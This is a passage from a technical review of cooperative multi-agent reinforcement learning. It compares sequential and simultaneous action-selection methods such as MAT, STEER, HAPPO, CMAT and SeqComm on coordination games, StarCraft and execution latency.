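with entropy bonuses that encourage variety in both predictions. The product $\rho_a\rho_i$ is the ordinary PPO ratio for the pair of choices, so both share one clipping range. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and a positive advantage, ratios of 1.04 and 1.04 multiply to 1.08, and neither probability has an incentive to rise further. Two separate losses would have allowed both to keep rising.

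Takayama and Fujita also tried a weighted sum of separate losses, which performed worse on both HalfCheetah and a StarCraft map. Giving more weight to the order loss made the network more certain about which agent should act next, but produced the worst performance.

On HalfCheetah, AOAD-MAT averaged a reward of 13,686 over five runs, compared with 11,970 for MAT. But MAT reached 12,778 with a smaller clipping range and adjusted training passes, so almost half of the improvement was possible without learning an order. The remaining difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either method.

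In StarCraft, nearly all the methods eventually reached a 100% win rate, so Takayama and Fujita compared averages over the best part of each learning curve. The table uses the best half of the evaluation points.

| StarCraft map | AOAD-MAT | MAT with adjusted settings | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines against 6 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 93.2 |
| MMM2 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 97.4 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 99.6 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
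| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 95.3 | 93.1 | 99.2 |

On this measure, the method in *AOAD-MAT* comes first on only two of the four maps, and ordinary MAT did clearly better on the last one. The paper nevertheless reports that its method consistently outperforms the alternatives.

The choice of hand-picked first agent also affected the results. On the two maps with identical units, win rates were more stable when the first agent started in the centre or among its teammates. On MMM2, where units have different roles, its starting position mattered less.

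### STEER: leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action, and the followers give their best replies. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Asynchronous Action Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this idea in the Stackelberg Decision Transformer (STEER). For a leader with return $J_1$ and a follower with return $J_2$, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi_1} J_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_2\in\arg\max_{\pi_2'}J_2(\pi_1,\pi_2').$$

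If the agents have different rewards, changing the leader can change the solution. If they share one reward, $J_1=J_2$, so the leader and follower together maximise the team's return. With full observation, the exact solution is then the best joint policy, whichever agent leads.

STEER orders the agents by their identity numbers. Like SrSv, it estimates a separate value for each agent that accounts for earlier agents' actions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a game in which each agent has three actions. The best joint action earns 10, a safe one earns 2 and two other joint actions incur a penalty. With a penalty of −100, STEER found the best joint action in all 100 trials and MAT found it in none. With a penalty of −1,000, STEER found it in 72 trials.

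MAT's agents also choose in sequence, so sequential choice alone was not enough to solve the game. Zhang and colleagues attribute MAT's failure to its value estimate, which does not account for the actions of earlier agents. The two methods also have different network designs, so the value estimate may not be the only cause.

Zhang and colleagues then tested STEER in football with three priority orders and found that the order had a minimal effect. PMAT, by contrast, made gains in the same environment. The results may differ because STEER kept each order fixed, while PMAT could change it from step to step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best order may vary over time.

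### Does learning the order make the problem harder?

Zhao, Gao and Li object that methods such as PMAT add a search over $n!$ orders to an already difficult problem. In Hu and colleagues' ten-agent StarCraft tests, 5 million training steps amounted to fewer than two per possible order. PMAT does not have to try every order, because it learns one score per agent and similar observations produce similar scores. However, it can work only if those scores carry over to orders it has rarely or never tried.

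Zhao, Gao and Li also argue that a flexible order does not remove poor Nash equilibria. In their game, suppose both agents always choose A, whoever goes first and whatever the other has done. They then earn 1 in either order, so training does not push the scoring network towards one order over the other. If both agents chose B, they would earn 100.

CMAT does not need an order because all agents choose their actions simultaneously, based on a shared plan. In SeqComm, the agents negotiate an order among themselves.

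### Update order

The order in which agents update their policies is a separate choice from the order in which they act, and it matters even when they act simultaneously. HAPPO's monotonic improvement guarantee holds for any update order, but Kuba and colleagues' proof of convergence to Nash equilibria requires random orders. Only the first agent to update responds to partners that have not yet changed, so every agent must have some chance of updating first.

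Other sequential methods do not need this assumption. The convergence proof in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* begins with a fixed order and then allows the order to change between rounds. Bertsekas's policy iteration also reaches an agent-by-agent optimum without random orders.

The update order can determine which equilibrium a team reaches. This happens in Zhao, Gao and Li's game if the actors are independent, start by choosing at random, and switch completely to their better action when they update. If agent 1 updates first, it switches to A, agent 2 does the same, and the team earns 1. If agent 2 updates first, both end up choosing B and the team earns 100.

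Smaller policy updates can remove this difference. Agent 2 prefers B unless agent 1 chooses A more than 99.5% of the time. A normal PPO update by agent 1 would not move its policy nearly that far, so agent 2 would still move towards B, and agent 1 would soon have reason to do the same.

A2PO chooses its update order using a semi-greedy rule. Let $e$ be the set of agents already updated in this round. The agent in position $k$ is

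$$\mathcal R(k)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_{i\notin e}\ \mathbb E\big[|A|\big] & \text{if } k \text{ is even},\\[4pt] \text{a random agent not in } e & \text{if } k \text{ is odd}.\end{cases}$$

The expectation is over states and agent $i$'s actions, and $A$ is the corrected advantage after the updates so far. The greedy half of the rule gives priority to agents whose actions appear to make the most difference. Wang and colleagues include the random half because a purely greedy order may make training converge too early.

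In the ablation by Wang and colleagues, the semi-greedy rule outperformed the alternatives, including a fixed order, on every task tested. The error bound does not explain this advantage. For small steps, each pair of agents contributes a term proportional to $\alpha_i\alpha_j$, the product of their policy shifts, regardless of which agent updates first, so the total is almost the same in every order. Wang and colleagues leave the theory of selection rules to future work.

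A2PO also uses a narrower clipping range for agents that update early, because all the later agents have to adapt to their changes:

$$\epsilon_k=\epsilon\Big(c+(1-c)\frac{k}{n}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With four agents, $\epsilon=0.2$ and $c=0.5$, the ranges are 0.125, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.2. In a separate ablation, this adjustment also improved performance.

### Sensitivity to input order

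A policy can depend on the order of agents even if they neither act nor update in sequence. A transformer receives the agents' observations as a list, and its output may change when the same observations appear in a different order. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, tested this with a policy of the form

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i\mid o).$$

Each agent's action probabilities depend on every agent's observations but not on the actions the others choose. The policy therefore has no execution order, and the experiment measures only sensitivity to input order. Shuffling the agents in MAT could change both the input order and the execution order, so the same test would not show which one caused a difference in the results.

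Three simulated agents had to spread out and cover three landmarks. The network received each agent's identity and position in the list as extra inputs. Thakur and Singhal shuffled the list, matched the outputs back to the original agents and counted how often an agent's most probable action changed. They then added a training penalty for differences between the two sets of outputs. The table shows averages over three training runs.

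| Weight of penalty | Actions changed by shuffling | Steps on which all agents chose the same action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.498 | 0.187 | −34.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.196 | 0.739 | −41.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.112 | 0.878 | −34.13 |

Without the penalty, shuffling changed about half the actions. The weaker penalty reduced that share to about a fifth, but it also made the agents choose identical actions on almost three-quarters of steps. Thakur and Singhal call this action collapse. If the network gives every agent the same action probabilities regardless of the observations, shuffling the list makes no difference, so the policy passes the shuffling test without having learned to coordinate.

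The average returns do not clearly show that collapse lowers performance. The stronger penalty produced more identical actions than the weaker one but a higher average return, and its returns varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.13.

With four agents, a penalty weight of 0.01 made the policy collapse completely, so that all agents chose the same action at every step. Thakur and Singhal write that a much smaller weight gave the best return, but in their table the completely collapsed policy has the highest return, −28.04, compared with −58.43 for the policy without a penalty. Each four-agent result comes from a single training run, so the ranking may be due to chance.

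A network can also be designed to ignore input order. Self-attention treats its inputs as an unordered set if the network receives no identity numbers or list positions. Agents with identical observations must then have the same action probabilities, though agents with different observations can still act differently.

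## How each scheme settles on poor joint choices

A team can end training with a joint choice far worse than the best one its policies can represent. Early in training, each agent judges its actions by what its untrained partners do at the same time or in reply, so its part in the best joint action can seem like a poor choice until the partners have learned theirs. This happens in both simultaneous and sequential schemes, but they get stuck in different ways.

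### Independent actors in the Climb Game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the Climb Game to show how indirect the route to an equilibrium can be. The table reproduces the game's rewards, with each agent's actions numbered from 1 to 3. It also shows each action's average reward against a partner that acts at random and its reward when the partner plays the best reply.

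| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 | Average | With best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 | 11 |
| Agent 1: action 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 | 7 |
| Agent 1: action 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 | 6 |
| *Agent 2's average* | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | | |
| *With best reply* | 11 | 7 | 5 | | |

For both agents, action 3 has the highest payoff when averaged over the other agent's actions, but the lowest when the other agent gives its best reply. Independent actors that start at random follow the averages and so favour action 3, a problem called relative overgeneralisation.

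If agent 2 chose only between actions 1 and 3, it would have to choose action 1 more than 31% of the time for action 1 to become attractive to agent 1. If it chose only between actions 1 and 2, the threshold would be 77%, because of the penalty of 30. But agent 2 is moving away from action 1 for the same reasons as agent 1.

Once both agents mostly choose action 3, they earn 5 and can still improve in two steps. First, agent 2 gains by switching to action 2, which raises the reward to 6, but only once agent 1's probability of choosing action 1 falls below 1/31, assuming it otherwise chooses action 3. Then, once agent 2 chooses action 2 more than five times in six, agent 1 also gains by switching to action 2. Claus and Boutilier's agents followed this path to a Nash equilibrium, where the team earns 7.

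Other learners settle at different payoffs in this game. Lyu and colleagues' actors stayed at 5. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), agents played the game 25 times per episode. MAPPO and HAPPO scored 175 per episode, or 7 per round, and HATRPO scored 150, or 6 per round. HAPPO, which updates agents sequentially, therefore did no better than MAPPO here. Sequential updates prevent agents from making changes that clash, but each agent still responds to its partners' current behavior.

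Learning the value of every joint action does not solve the problem either. Claus and Boutilier compared agents that learned values only for their own actions with agents that learned joint values and counted their partners' choices. The second group did little better, because weighting the joint values by those counts gave them much the same averages as the first group. Centralised critics have the same problem.

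The problem also occurs beyond small tables of rewards. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows that policy gradients suffer from relative overgeneralisation in games with continuous actions, where these methods search only near the current joint action. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (2022) proves that gradient descent can get stuck in local optima when policies are decentralised, in both policy gradient and value decomposition methods.

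### The same game with an auto-regressive pair

If agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 sees its choice, the averages still mislead agent 1 until agent 2 replies well. The outcome depends on whether agent 2 learns good replies before agent 1 stops choosing action 1.

With exact gradients and a random start, the team ends up earning 11. Suppose each agent stores its action probabilities in a table, agent 2's table has a separate row for each of agent 1's actions, and both agents learn at the same rate. Agent 1's probability of choosing action 1 first drops from 0.33 to about 0.20, while agent 2 quickly learns to avoid the −30. Eventually agent 2 responds to action 1 correctly about 65% of the time and with the penalised action about 9% of the time. By then, action 1 is worth more to agent 1 than action 3, so agent 1 starts choosing it more often again.

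*Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes relative overgeneralisation in policy updates from relative overgeneralisation in execution. When agents act in sequence, agent 2 doesn't have to guess agent 1's action during execution, but agent 1's policy updates still depend on agent 2's current replies.

Agent 2 also gets less practice with actions that agent 1 rarely chooses. If $\phi(a_2 \mid a_1)$ is the score that determines how likely agent 2 is to reply to $a_1$ with $a_2$, the gradient for that score is

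$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi(a_2 \mid a_1)} = \pi_1(a_1)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid a_1)\,\big[r(a_1, a_2) - q(a_1)\big],$$

where $q(a_1)$ is the average reward after $a_1$ under agent 2's current replies. The factor $\pi_1(a_1)$ slows learning in proportion to how seldom agent 1 takes the action. Finding the best joint action therefore requires agent 2 to learn good replies even to actions that agent 1 has begun to avoid.

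### When exact gradients succeed and samples fail

In the game from *Bridging MARL to SARL*, the team earns 1 if both agents choose A and 100 if both choose B, but loses 100 if agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 responds with A.

When agent 2 replies at random, A has a slightly higher expected reward than B, so agent 1 starts to move towards A. With exact gradients, this reverses almost immediately, because agent 2's reply to B improves 200 times as fast, measured in log-odds, as agent 1 moves towards A. B becomes the better choice for agent 1 once agent 2 answers it with B more than 50.25% of the time. By then agent 1's probability of choosing A has risen by less than 0.00001, and the team goes on to earn 100.

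The outcome changes with a worse starting point, where agent 1 chooses at random and agent 2 has learned to answer both A and B with A. This could easily happen in a neural network trained mostly on cases where agent 1 chose A, since the same weights produce both replies. The table shows how far agent 1 moves away from B under exact gradients before agent 2's reply improves enough to bring it back.

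| Agent 2's initial probability of answering B with B | Agent 1's lowest probability of choosing B |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 50% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.05% |
| 1% | About $10^{-21}$ |

Although the team always recovers in theory, in practice agents learn from sampled episodes, which will effectively never include an action with a probability of $10^{-21}$.

Sampling can also lead the agents toward a poor joint choice from a random start. Suppose agent 2 answers B with A in the first episode, and both agents then take a plain gradient step on the log-odds of their actions, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a value estimate of zero. Agent 1's probability of choosing B falls from 0.5 to 0.007. Agent 2 learns from the same loss and now answers B correctly 99.3% of the time, but agent 1 will try B only about once in 150 episodes. At a learning rate of 0.2, agent 1 would try B about once in 22,000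 episodes.

The failure therefore depends on large steps and too little exploration, and is not inevitable when agents act in sequence. PPO's clip would remove the incentive to lower agent 1's probability of B below 0.4 in one round, so the same failure would take several unlucky rounds. *Bridging MARL to SARL* uses the game as an illustration and includes no experiment on it.

### Replies that never get corrected

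An auto-regressive team can stay at a poor Nash equilibrium indefinitely if agent 1 stops choosing B. Suppose agent 1 always chooses A, and agent 2 would reply with A to either action. The team earns 1. If agent 1 alone switched to B, the team would lose 100. If agent 2 alone changed how it replies to B, the team would still earn 1, because agent 1 never chooses B. Neither agent can gain by changing its own policy, so this is an equilibrium. Training never corrects agent 2's bad reply to B, because the gradient for that reply contains the factor $\pi_1(B)$, which is zero.

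Independent actors that both choose A are also stuck, but for a different reason. To reach the reward of 100, one of them has to switch to B first, and the team earns less until the other follows. In the auto-regressive team, agent 2 could correct its reply to B without lowering the team's reward, and agent 1 would then gain 99 by switching to B, but no gradient moves the agents towards these changes.

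If every reply were optimal, including replies to actions that agent 1 never takes, the team would always find the best joint action. The argument is backward induction. Let $W(a_{1:i})$ be the best reward still available after agents 1 to $i$ have chosen:

$$W(a_{1:n}) = r(a_1, \dots, a_n), \qquad W(a_{1:i}) = \max_{a_{i+1}} W(a_{1:i+1}).$$

The last agent picks the best action for each sequence of earlier choices. The agent before it can then compare its options by the rewards they will lead to. The same holds for each earlier agent back to agent 1, whose best option leads to the maximum of $r$ over all joint actions. In games with several time steps, $r$ becomes the return when the team plays optimally after the current joint action.

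Research on leader-follower methods relies on this property. *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination* (2019) points out that in a cooperative game a Stackelberg equilibrium always gives the best outcome, while a Nash equilibrium may not. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (2026) presents sequential acting as a response to the shortcomings of methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium, such as HATRPO. But acting in sequence produces a Stackelberg equilibrium only if training also makes the later agents' replies optimal, and MAT's failure on the game that STEER solved suggests that this does not always happen.

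### Four ways to coordinate badly

The Climb Game and the A/B game both involve penalties and early commitment. Agents can also fail to coordinate when they aim for different but equally good solutions, as in the XOR game, or when errors pass from one agent to the next along a chain.

| Failure | When agents act simultaneously | When agents act in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Clash between equally good solutions | Each agent may pick a different solution | Later agents can follow the solution that earlier ones have started |
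| Caution under penalties | Each agent avoids an action that its partners might not match | Early agents avoid an action until later ones reliably match it |
| Early commitment | Leaving a poor equilibrium takes several changes at once, at a cost until all are made | Early agents stop taking an action, so later agents stop learning how to reply |
| Errors passed along the chain | One agent's slip leaves its partners' choices unchanged | A slip puts later agents in a situation they have rarely practised |

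The length of the chain also affects how cautious the first agent is. Suppose a team earns 10 if every agent does its part in a plan, loses 10 if any later agent fails, and earns 1 if the first agent declines to start. If each later agent gets its part right 90% of the time, starting the plan is worth 8 on average in a team of two. In a team of eight, all seven later agents succeed only 48% of the time, so starting is worth −0.4 and the first agent does better to decline. For that team, starting becomes the better choice only when each later agent is right about 92% of the time.

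For auto-regressive teams, the most direct remedy is to train good replies in the later agents before the earlier agents settle on their choices. SeeUPO does this by updating the last agent first, and ACE does it by valuing each action by the best reply that later agents can make. Researchers have tested most other remedies on agents that act simultaneously.

### Ignoring disappointing outcomes

An agent can take the right action and still get a bad result only because its partner took the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues' OptiMAPPO therefore ignores bad results by replacing MAPPO's advantage $\hat A$ with $\max(\hat A, 0)$, so an update never directly lowers the probability of the action an agent took. A softer version uses $\max(\eta \hat A, \hat A)$, where $\eta$ ranges from 0 (full optimism) to 1 (ordinary MAPPO).

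In the Climb Game, this removes the −30 from the updates. The team averages −3.4 at the start, so even a reward of 0 is above average, and the updates still reinforce action 3 most strongly for agent 1. The average rises as the team improves. Once it reaches 6, only the rewards of 7 and 11 have positive advantages, of 1 and 5.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the Penalty Game, another of Claus and Boutilier's examples. The team earns 10 if both agents choose action 1 or both choose action 3, and 2 if both choose action 2. If one chooses action 1 and the other action 3, the reward is $k$, which is zero or negative. All other combinations earn nothing. The table shows returns over 25 rounds.

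| Game | MAPPO | HAPPO | HATRPO | OptiMAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb Game | 175 | 175 | 150 | 275 |
| Penalty Game, $k = 0$ | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Penalty Game, $k$ from −25 to −100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |

The sudden drop comes from the average payoffs. Against a partner who chooses at random, actions 1 and 3 have an average payoff of $(10+k)/3$ and action 2, the safe action, has an average of 2/3, so action 2 looks best whenever $k$ is below −8.

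General-purpose exploration did not help. MAPPO with noise added to its advantages and MAVEN, which conditions the team's values on a shared hidden variable, both scored 175 in the Climb Game and 50 in the Penalty Game at every penalty tested. Such exploration makes agents try unfamiliar actions, but these agents had already tried the good actions and learned to avoid them after poor results.

OptiMAPPO learned more slowly than its rivals at first on simulated robots, because its optimistic update discards information from bad outcomes. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the update can go wrong when rewards are random. Suppose one option gives a reward of 20 or −30 with equal probability, and another always gives 2. An agent that ignores the bad outcomes will come to prefer the first option, even though its average reward is −5. They proved that an optimal policy stays optimal under their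 update, but this does not rule out getting stuck at a poor one.

Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, dealt with penalties by altering the task's reward function to create easier versions. They trained the agents on those first, then carried over the learned values and stored experience. This curriculum helped QMIX, HAPPO and HATRPO overcome severe relative overgeneralisation. In the Penalty Game, for example, agents could start with a penalty smaller than 8 and face larger ones once they had learned to choose matching actions.

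### Judging actions by the best reply

Agents can also choose deliberately between equilibria. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built on the fact that agents with a shared reward all prefer the same outcome. Each agent can therefore assume that its partners will help to reach it. Their algorithm, Pareto-AC, trains agent $i$'s actor on the value

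$$\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

which replaces the partners' actual behaviour with their best reply. In the Climb Game, agent 1 then prefers action 1 from the start, like the first agent in a well-trained chain. The actors still act independently after training.

This assumption can fail when there are several best replies. Claus and Boutilier tried a similar rule in 1998, with agents choosing at random but favouring actions with high best-reply values. It did poorly in the Penalty Game because actions 1 and 3 both had a value of 10, and the agents had no basis for choosing the same one. When the agents multiplied each value by the estimated probability that their partner would make the matching choice, they reached an optimal equilibrium every time. Christianos and colleagues found the same problem in Friends-QL, a Q-learning method based on best replies. It solved the Climb Game,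 but in the Penalty Game its agents sometimes picked different solutions and lost 100.

Pareto-AC was the only method tested that found the best outcome in all three games, which were the Penalty Game and the two-agent and three-agent Climb Games. Its success in the Penalty Game is harder to explain, since its objective also gives actions 1 and 3 the same value. MAPPO also reached the best outcome in the Penalty Game, with a penalty of 100, which contradicts Zhao and colleagues' result. The averages favour the safe action, so differences in how the two groups trained MAPPO probably matter.

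Pareto-AC also worked in larger tasks. In one version of Level-Based Foraging, two agents on a grid earn 1 for collecting food together and lose 0.6 for a failed attempt. Only Pareto-AC and its approximate version, PACDCG, achieved returns well above zero. In Boulder Push, where an agent that pushes alone is penalized, Pareto-AC had negative returns for the first half of training and then overtook every other method. Its agents kept trying to push until they had both learned to do it together.

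Computing the best reply takes a lot of computation in large teams. With ten agents and four actions each, an agent's nine partners have 262,144 possible joint replies. PACDCG avoids searching them all by adding up values for single agents and pairs of agents. This was enough for the two-agent Climb Game but not for the three-agent version, where the best reward requires all three agents to match.

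### Keeping policies random for longer

A third approach delays commitment by rewarding randomness. Liu and colleagues developed Heterogeneous-Agent Soft Actor-Critic (HASAC), whose agents act independently and update in sequence. HASAC adds each policy's entropy to the reward, multiplied by a temperature $\alpha$. Its policies converge to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent favours better actions without ruling out the others:

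$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[Q(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big]\Big).$$

In the matrix game where HAPPO and MAPPO settled on both agents choosing action 1, that pair gives a reward of 5, matching on action 3 gives 20, and every mismatch gives −20. An agent therefore does better with action 3 than with action 1 once its partner picks action 3 more than 5/8 as often as action 1. At the start, each agent picks action 3 only 1/3 as often. With a temperature of 10, agent 1's first update raises its own ratio to about 0.50, and agent 2's update raises agent 2's to 0.76. Because 0.76 is above 5/8, agent 1 does better with action 3 from then on, and the pair moves to the best equilibrium.

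The temperature has to be right. The next table gives the final policies that Liu and colleagues calculated and the average reward those policies would earn.

| Temperature | Probability of action 1 | Probability of action 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 16.6 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.47 | −7.3 |

At low temperatures the agents still commit too early. At high temperatures they favour the right action but keep choosing mismatched actions, and the penalties cancel most or all of the gain. In actual training, a temperature of 5 was already enough for the agents to reach action 3, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the randomness of learning from samples. HASAC can also adjust the temperature automatically.

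In an auto-regressive team, a bonus for randomness would also keep early agents trying actions that later agents still respond to badly, but large penalties make this difficult. If agent 2 always responds to B with A in the A/B game, then under the same formula with a temperature of 10, agent 1 chooses B about once in 24,000 episodes. A temperature of 50 would raise that to about one in nine, but the agents would also behave much more randomly after they had learned to coordinate.

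## What acting in sequence costs at execution, and ways to avoid the cost

In an auto-regressive team, each agent chooses after the ones before it, so the team cannot act until the last agent has chosen. In a simulator that pauses for the joint action, the wait only adds computing time. But a walking robot keeps moving while its controller calculates, so a team that chooses in sequence has to finish before the next control deadline. Independent actors avoid the wait, and several designs try to keep some benefits of sequential choice without the delay.

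### Messages, decoding steps and a deadline

Later agents can learn of earlier actions in two ways. In MAT, a central controller gathers every agent's observation, runs the encoder once, runs the decoder once for each agent, and sends out the actions. In Fu and colleagues' factorisation, each agent needs only its own observation but must broadcast its action before the next agent can choose. They assume a perfect channel for these broadcasts.

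Suppose a team must act every 20 milliseconds, one pass through a network takes 1 millisecond, and one message takes 4 milliseconds. Messages that do not depend on one another travel at the same time. The table gives the delay, in milliseconds, before the whole team can act.

| Agents | Independent actors | Agents share observations, then choose at once | Central controller with MAT's decoder | Agents broadcast actions in turn |
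|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 17 | 36 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 76 |

The central controller can meet the deadline with up to 11 agents, while the chain of broadcasts can meet it with up to four. A faster processor would help the controller much more than the chain, because most of the chain's delay comes from messages.

### Lost messages and missing agents

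When a message fails to arrive, a later agent has to act on incomplete information. Suppose robot 1 in the crate game tosses a fair coin and robot 2 copies it, which earns 8 on average. If one message in ten is lost and robot 2 goes left whenever that happens, the average falls to 7.7. This assumes that robot 2 has a sensible default. A network that always received its predecessors' actions in training could respond much worse when one is missing. Removing messages at random during training would expose it to missing messages before execution.

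An agent that fails can also stop the agents that act after it. If the third of eight agents fails, the five agents after it wait for its action unless the designer has set a time limit, and waiting out that limit uses up part of the time before the control deadline. With a central controller, one failure can stop the whole team. In *Bridging MARL to SARL*, Zhao, Gao and Li acknowledge this risk for their own centralised method. Agents that act independently keep choosing actions when a partner fails, although their policies may still depend on that partner doing its share of the task.

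Wen and colleagues tested a related problem by training MAT on an intact simulated running robot and then disabling one joint at a time. For three joints in the back leg, further training on 10% of the usual data gave higher rewards than full training from scratch on the damaged robot. They also moved a MAT policy trained on several StarCraft maps to new ones. Without further training, it won every game with eight marines but none with 27 marines against 30. After training on 10% of the usual data, it won 71% of the 27-marine games. These tests show that MAT can adapt to a changed team with more training, but not how well it performs when an agent fails in the middle of an episode.

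### What the simultaneous scheme costs instead

Independent actors need no messages when they act, but HAPPO slows their training because it updates them one after another. A simulated humanoid with 17 agents needs 17 successive policy updates per round. Wen and colleagues point out that these updates cannot run in parallel, which matters most for large teams. This delay ends with training, whereas an auto-regressive team must run its decoding steps at every decision. MAPPO avoids both delays, but its simultaneous updates lack HAPPO's protection against conflicting policy changes.

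A team can also share its observations and still choose all its actions at once. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes deep centralized multi-agent actor-critic (DCMAC), which uses the policy

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the whole team's history of actions and observations. DCMAC uses one set of weights for all agents, and a variant gives each agent its own.

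In the locked-door example, sharing robot 1's camera image lets both robots average 8, as MAT's robots do, without exchanging actions.

### CMAT: agreeing on a plan before acting

The Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT), the method in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, replaces MAT's sequence of actions with a sequence of vectors that describe a shared plan. At each time step it works as follows:

1. An encoder processes all the observations together. It receives no information about the agents' positions in the list, so their order does not matter.
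2. A small network computes several weighted averages of the encoded observations and compresses them into a single vector, $e^0$. The critic estimates the team's value from this vector.
3. A decoder produces further vectors $e^1, \dots, e^m$, each based on those before it.
4. A second compression step combines all of them into the consensus vector $c$.
5. Each agent's action probabilities depend on $c$ and on its own encoded observation, and all the agents choose at once.

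CMAT trains the team as if it were a single agent, using PPO with one importance ratio for the joint action. This ratio is the product of the agents' separate ratios, so the clip limits the team's combined change. With eight agents and a clip of 0.2, the product reaches the upper limit of 1.2 when each agent's ratio is about 1.023. A later fine-tuning stage freezes either the part that produces the plan or the part that chooses the actions, and keeps training the other.

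The consensus vector is a deterministic function of the observations, $c = \mu(o)$, so the joint policy is

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\big(a_i \mid o, \mu(o)\big).$$

For any given observations, $c$ is therefore constant and the agents choose independently. CMAT cannot represent an even mixture of the two XOR solutions, though it can always play one of them.

Zhao, Gao and Li state that CMAT can represent every policy that MAT can, and more, because $c$ could encode the earlier agents' actions. That would require $c$ to vary at random, which it does not in the method they train. With sufficiently flexible networks, MAT can instead represent every CMAT policy by ignoring the earlier actions. CMAT cannot represent correlated mixtures, but this does not reduce the return it can achieve, because it assumes full observation.

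The deterministic vector also weakens the explanation of how CMAT avoids MAT's failure in the A/B game, where the reward is 100 if both agents choose B but -100 if agent 2 answers B with A. According to that explanation, a bad result makes agent 1 less likely to choose B only under the current plan, and its response to a better plan stays intact. But a one-step game has only one observation, so CMAT produces the same plan every time until training changes its weights. Until then, agent 1 tries B less often, just as it would in MAT. The same weights also process every plan, so an update made under the current plan may change the response to a better one.

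CMAT does not remove the decoding delay by default either. Zhao, Gao and Li set the number of decoder steps $m$ equal to the number of agents, so eight agents still need eight steps in a row. Unlike MAT, CMAT allows fewer steps. They tested zero, half and twice the default, and found the default a good choice. They suggest that fewer steps may not produce a good plan and that more may add noise. CMAT also needs every observation in one place, which suits applications that already use central control, such as ride-hailing and traffic signals.

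### SeqComm: negotiating who goes first

Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication*, replaced the central controller with messages between agents. In their method, Sequential Communication (SeqComm), the agents first negotiate an execution order and then choose their actions in that order:

1. Each agent encodes its observation and broadcasts the result.
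2. Each agent imagines that it chooses first. It draws a few random orders for the others and uses a learned model of the environment to simulate what would follow.
3. The agents broadcast the average reward from their simulations, and the one with the highest average takes first place.
4. The remaining agents repeat the comparison for the next place, taking the places already filled as fixed.
5. Each agent chooses its action once it knows the actions of those ahead of it, and sends its choice to those behind. All the agents then act at the same time.

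If agent $i$ simulates $F$ orders for $H$ time steps each, the number it broadcasts is

$$v_i = \frac{1}{FH}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\gamma^{k-1}\,\hat r^{(f)}_{t+k},$$

where $\hat r^{(f)}_{t+k}$ is the predicted reward. Ding and colleagues used only one or two orders and between 5 and 20 steps, depending on the task.

The agents can simulate one another because they share network weights and have exchanged their encoded observations. In a cooperative navigation task, the agents let one that was far from every landmark choose its target first, and the others could then choose different ones. If a better-placed agent had gone first and taken the nearest landmark, the distant agent would have had to travel further.

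SeqComm avoids searching all $n!$ orders, but after an initial exchange of messages it needs $n-1$ more rounds, each carrying only a number and an action. With the 4-millisecond messages assumed above, eight agents would spend 32 milliseconds on communication alone. Ding and colleagues consider the method better suited to tasks that tolerate delay, such as dispatching electricity over minutes or managing stock over hours. They describe SeqComm as CTDE, but its agents need one another's observations and actions at execution, even though they need no central controller.

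The negotiated order outperformed both a fixed and a random order in every task that Ding and colleagues tested. They made communication especially valuable by hiding the agents from one another and, in StarCraft, cutting their sight range from 9 to 2. In two tasks with five agents each, letting every agent communicate with only its two nearest neighbours worked slightly better than letting it communicate with all four. Performance fell when the agents could not communicate at all.

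SeqComm can also handle a different number of agents than it was trained with, because its attention layers accept any number of messages. Ding and colleagues trained it with five agents, then compared it at other team sizes with fixed-order teams trained directly at those sizes.

| Task | Agents in test | SeqComm trained with five agents | Fixed order, trained at the new size |
|---|---|---|---|
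| Cooperative navigation | 3 | −0.76 | −0.83 |
| Cooperative navigation | 7 | −1.57 | −1.79 |
| Predator and prey | 7 | −1.31 | −1.89 |

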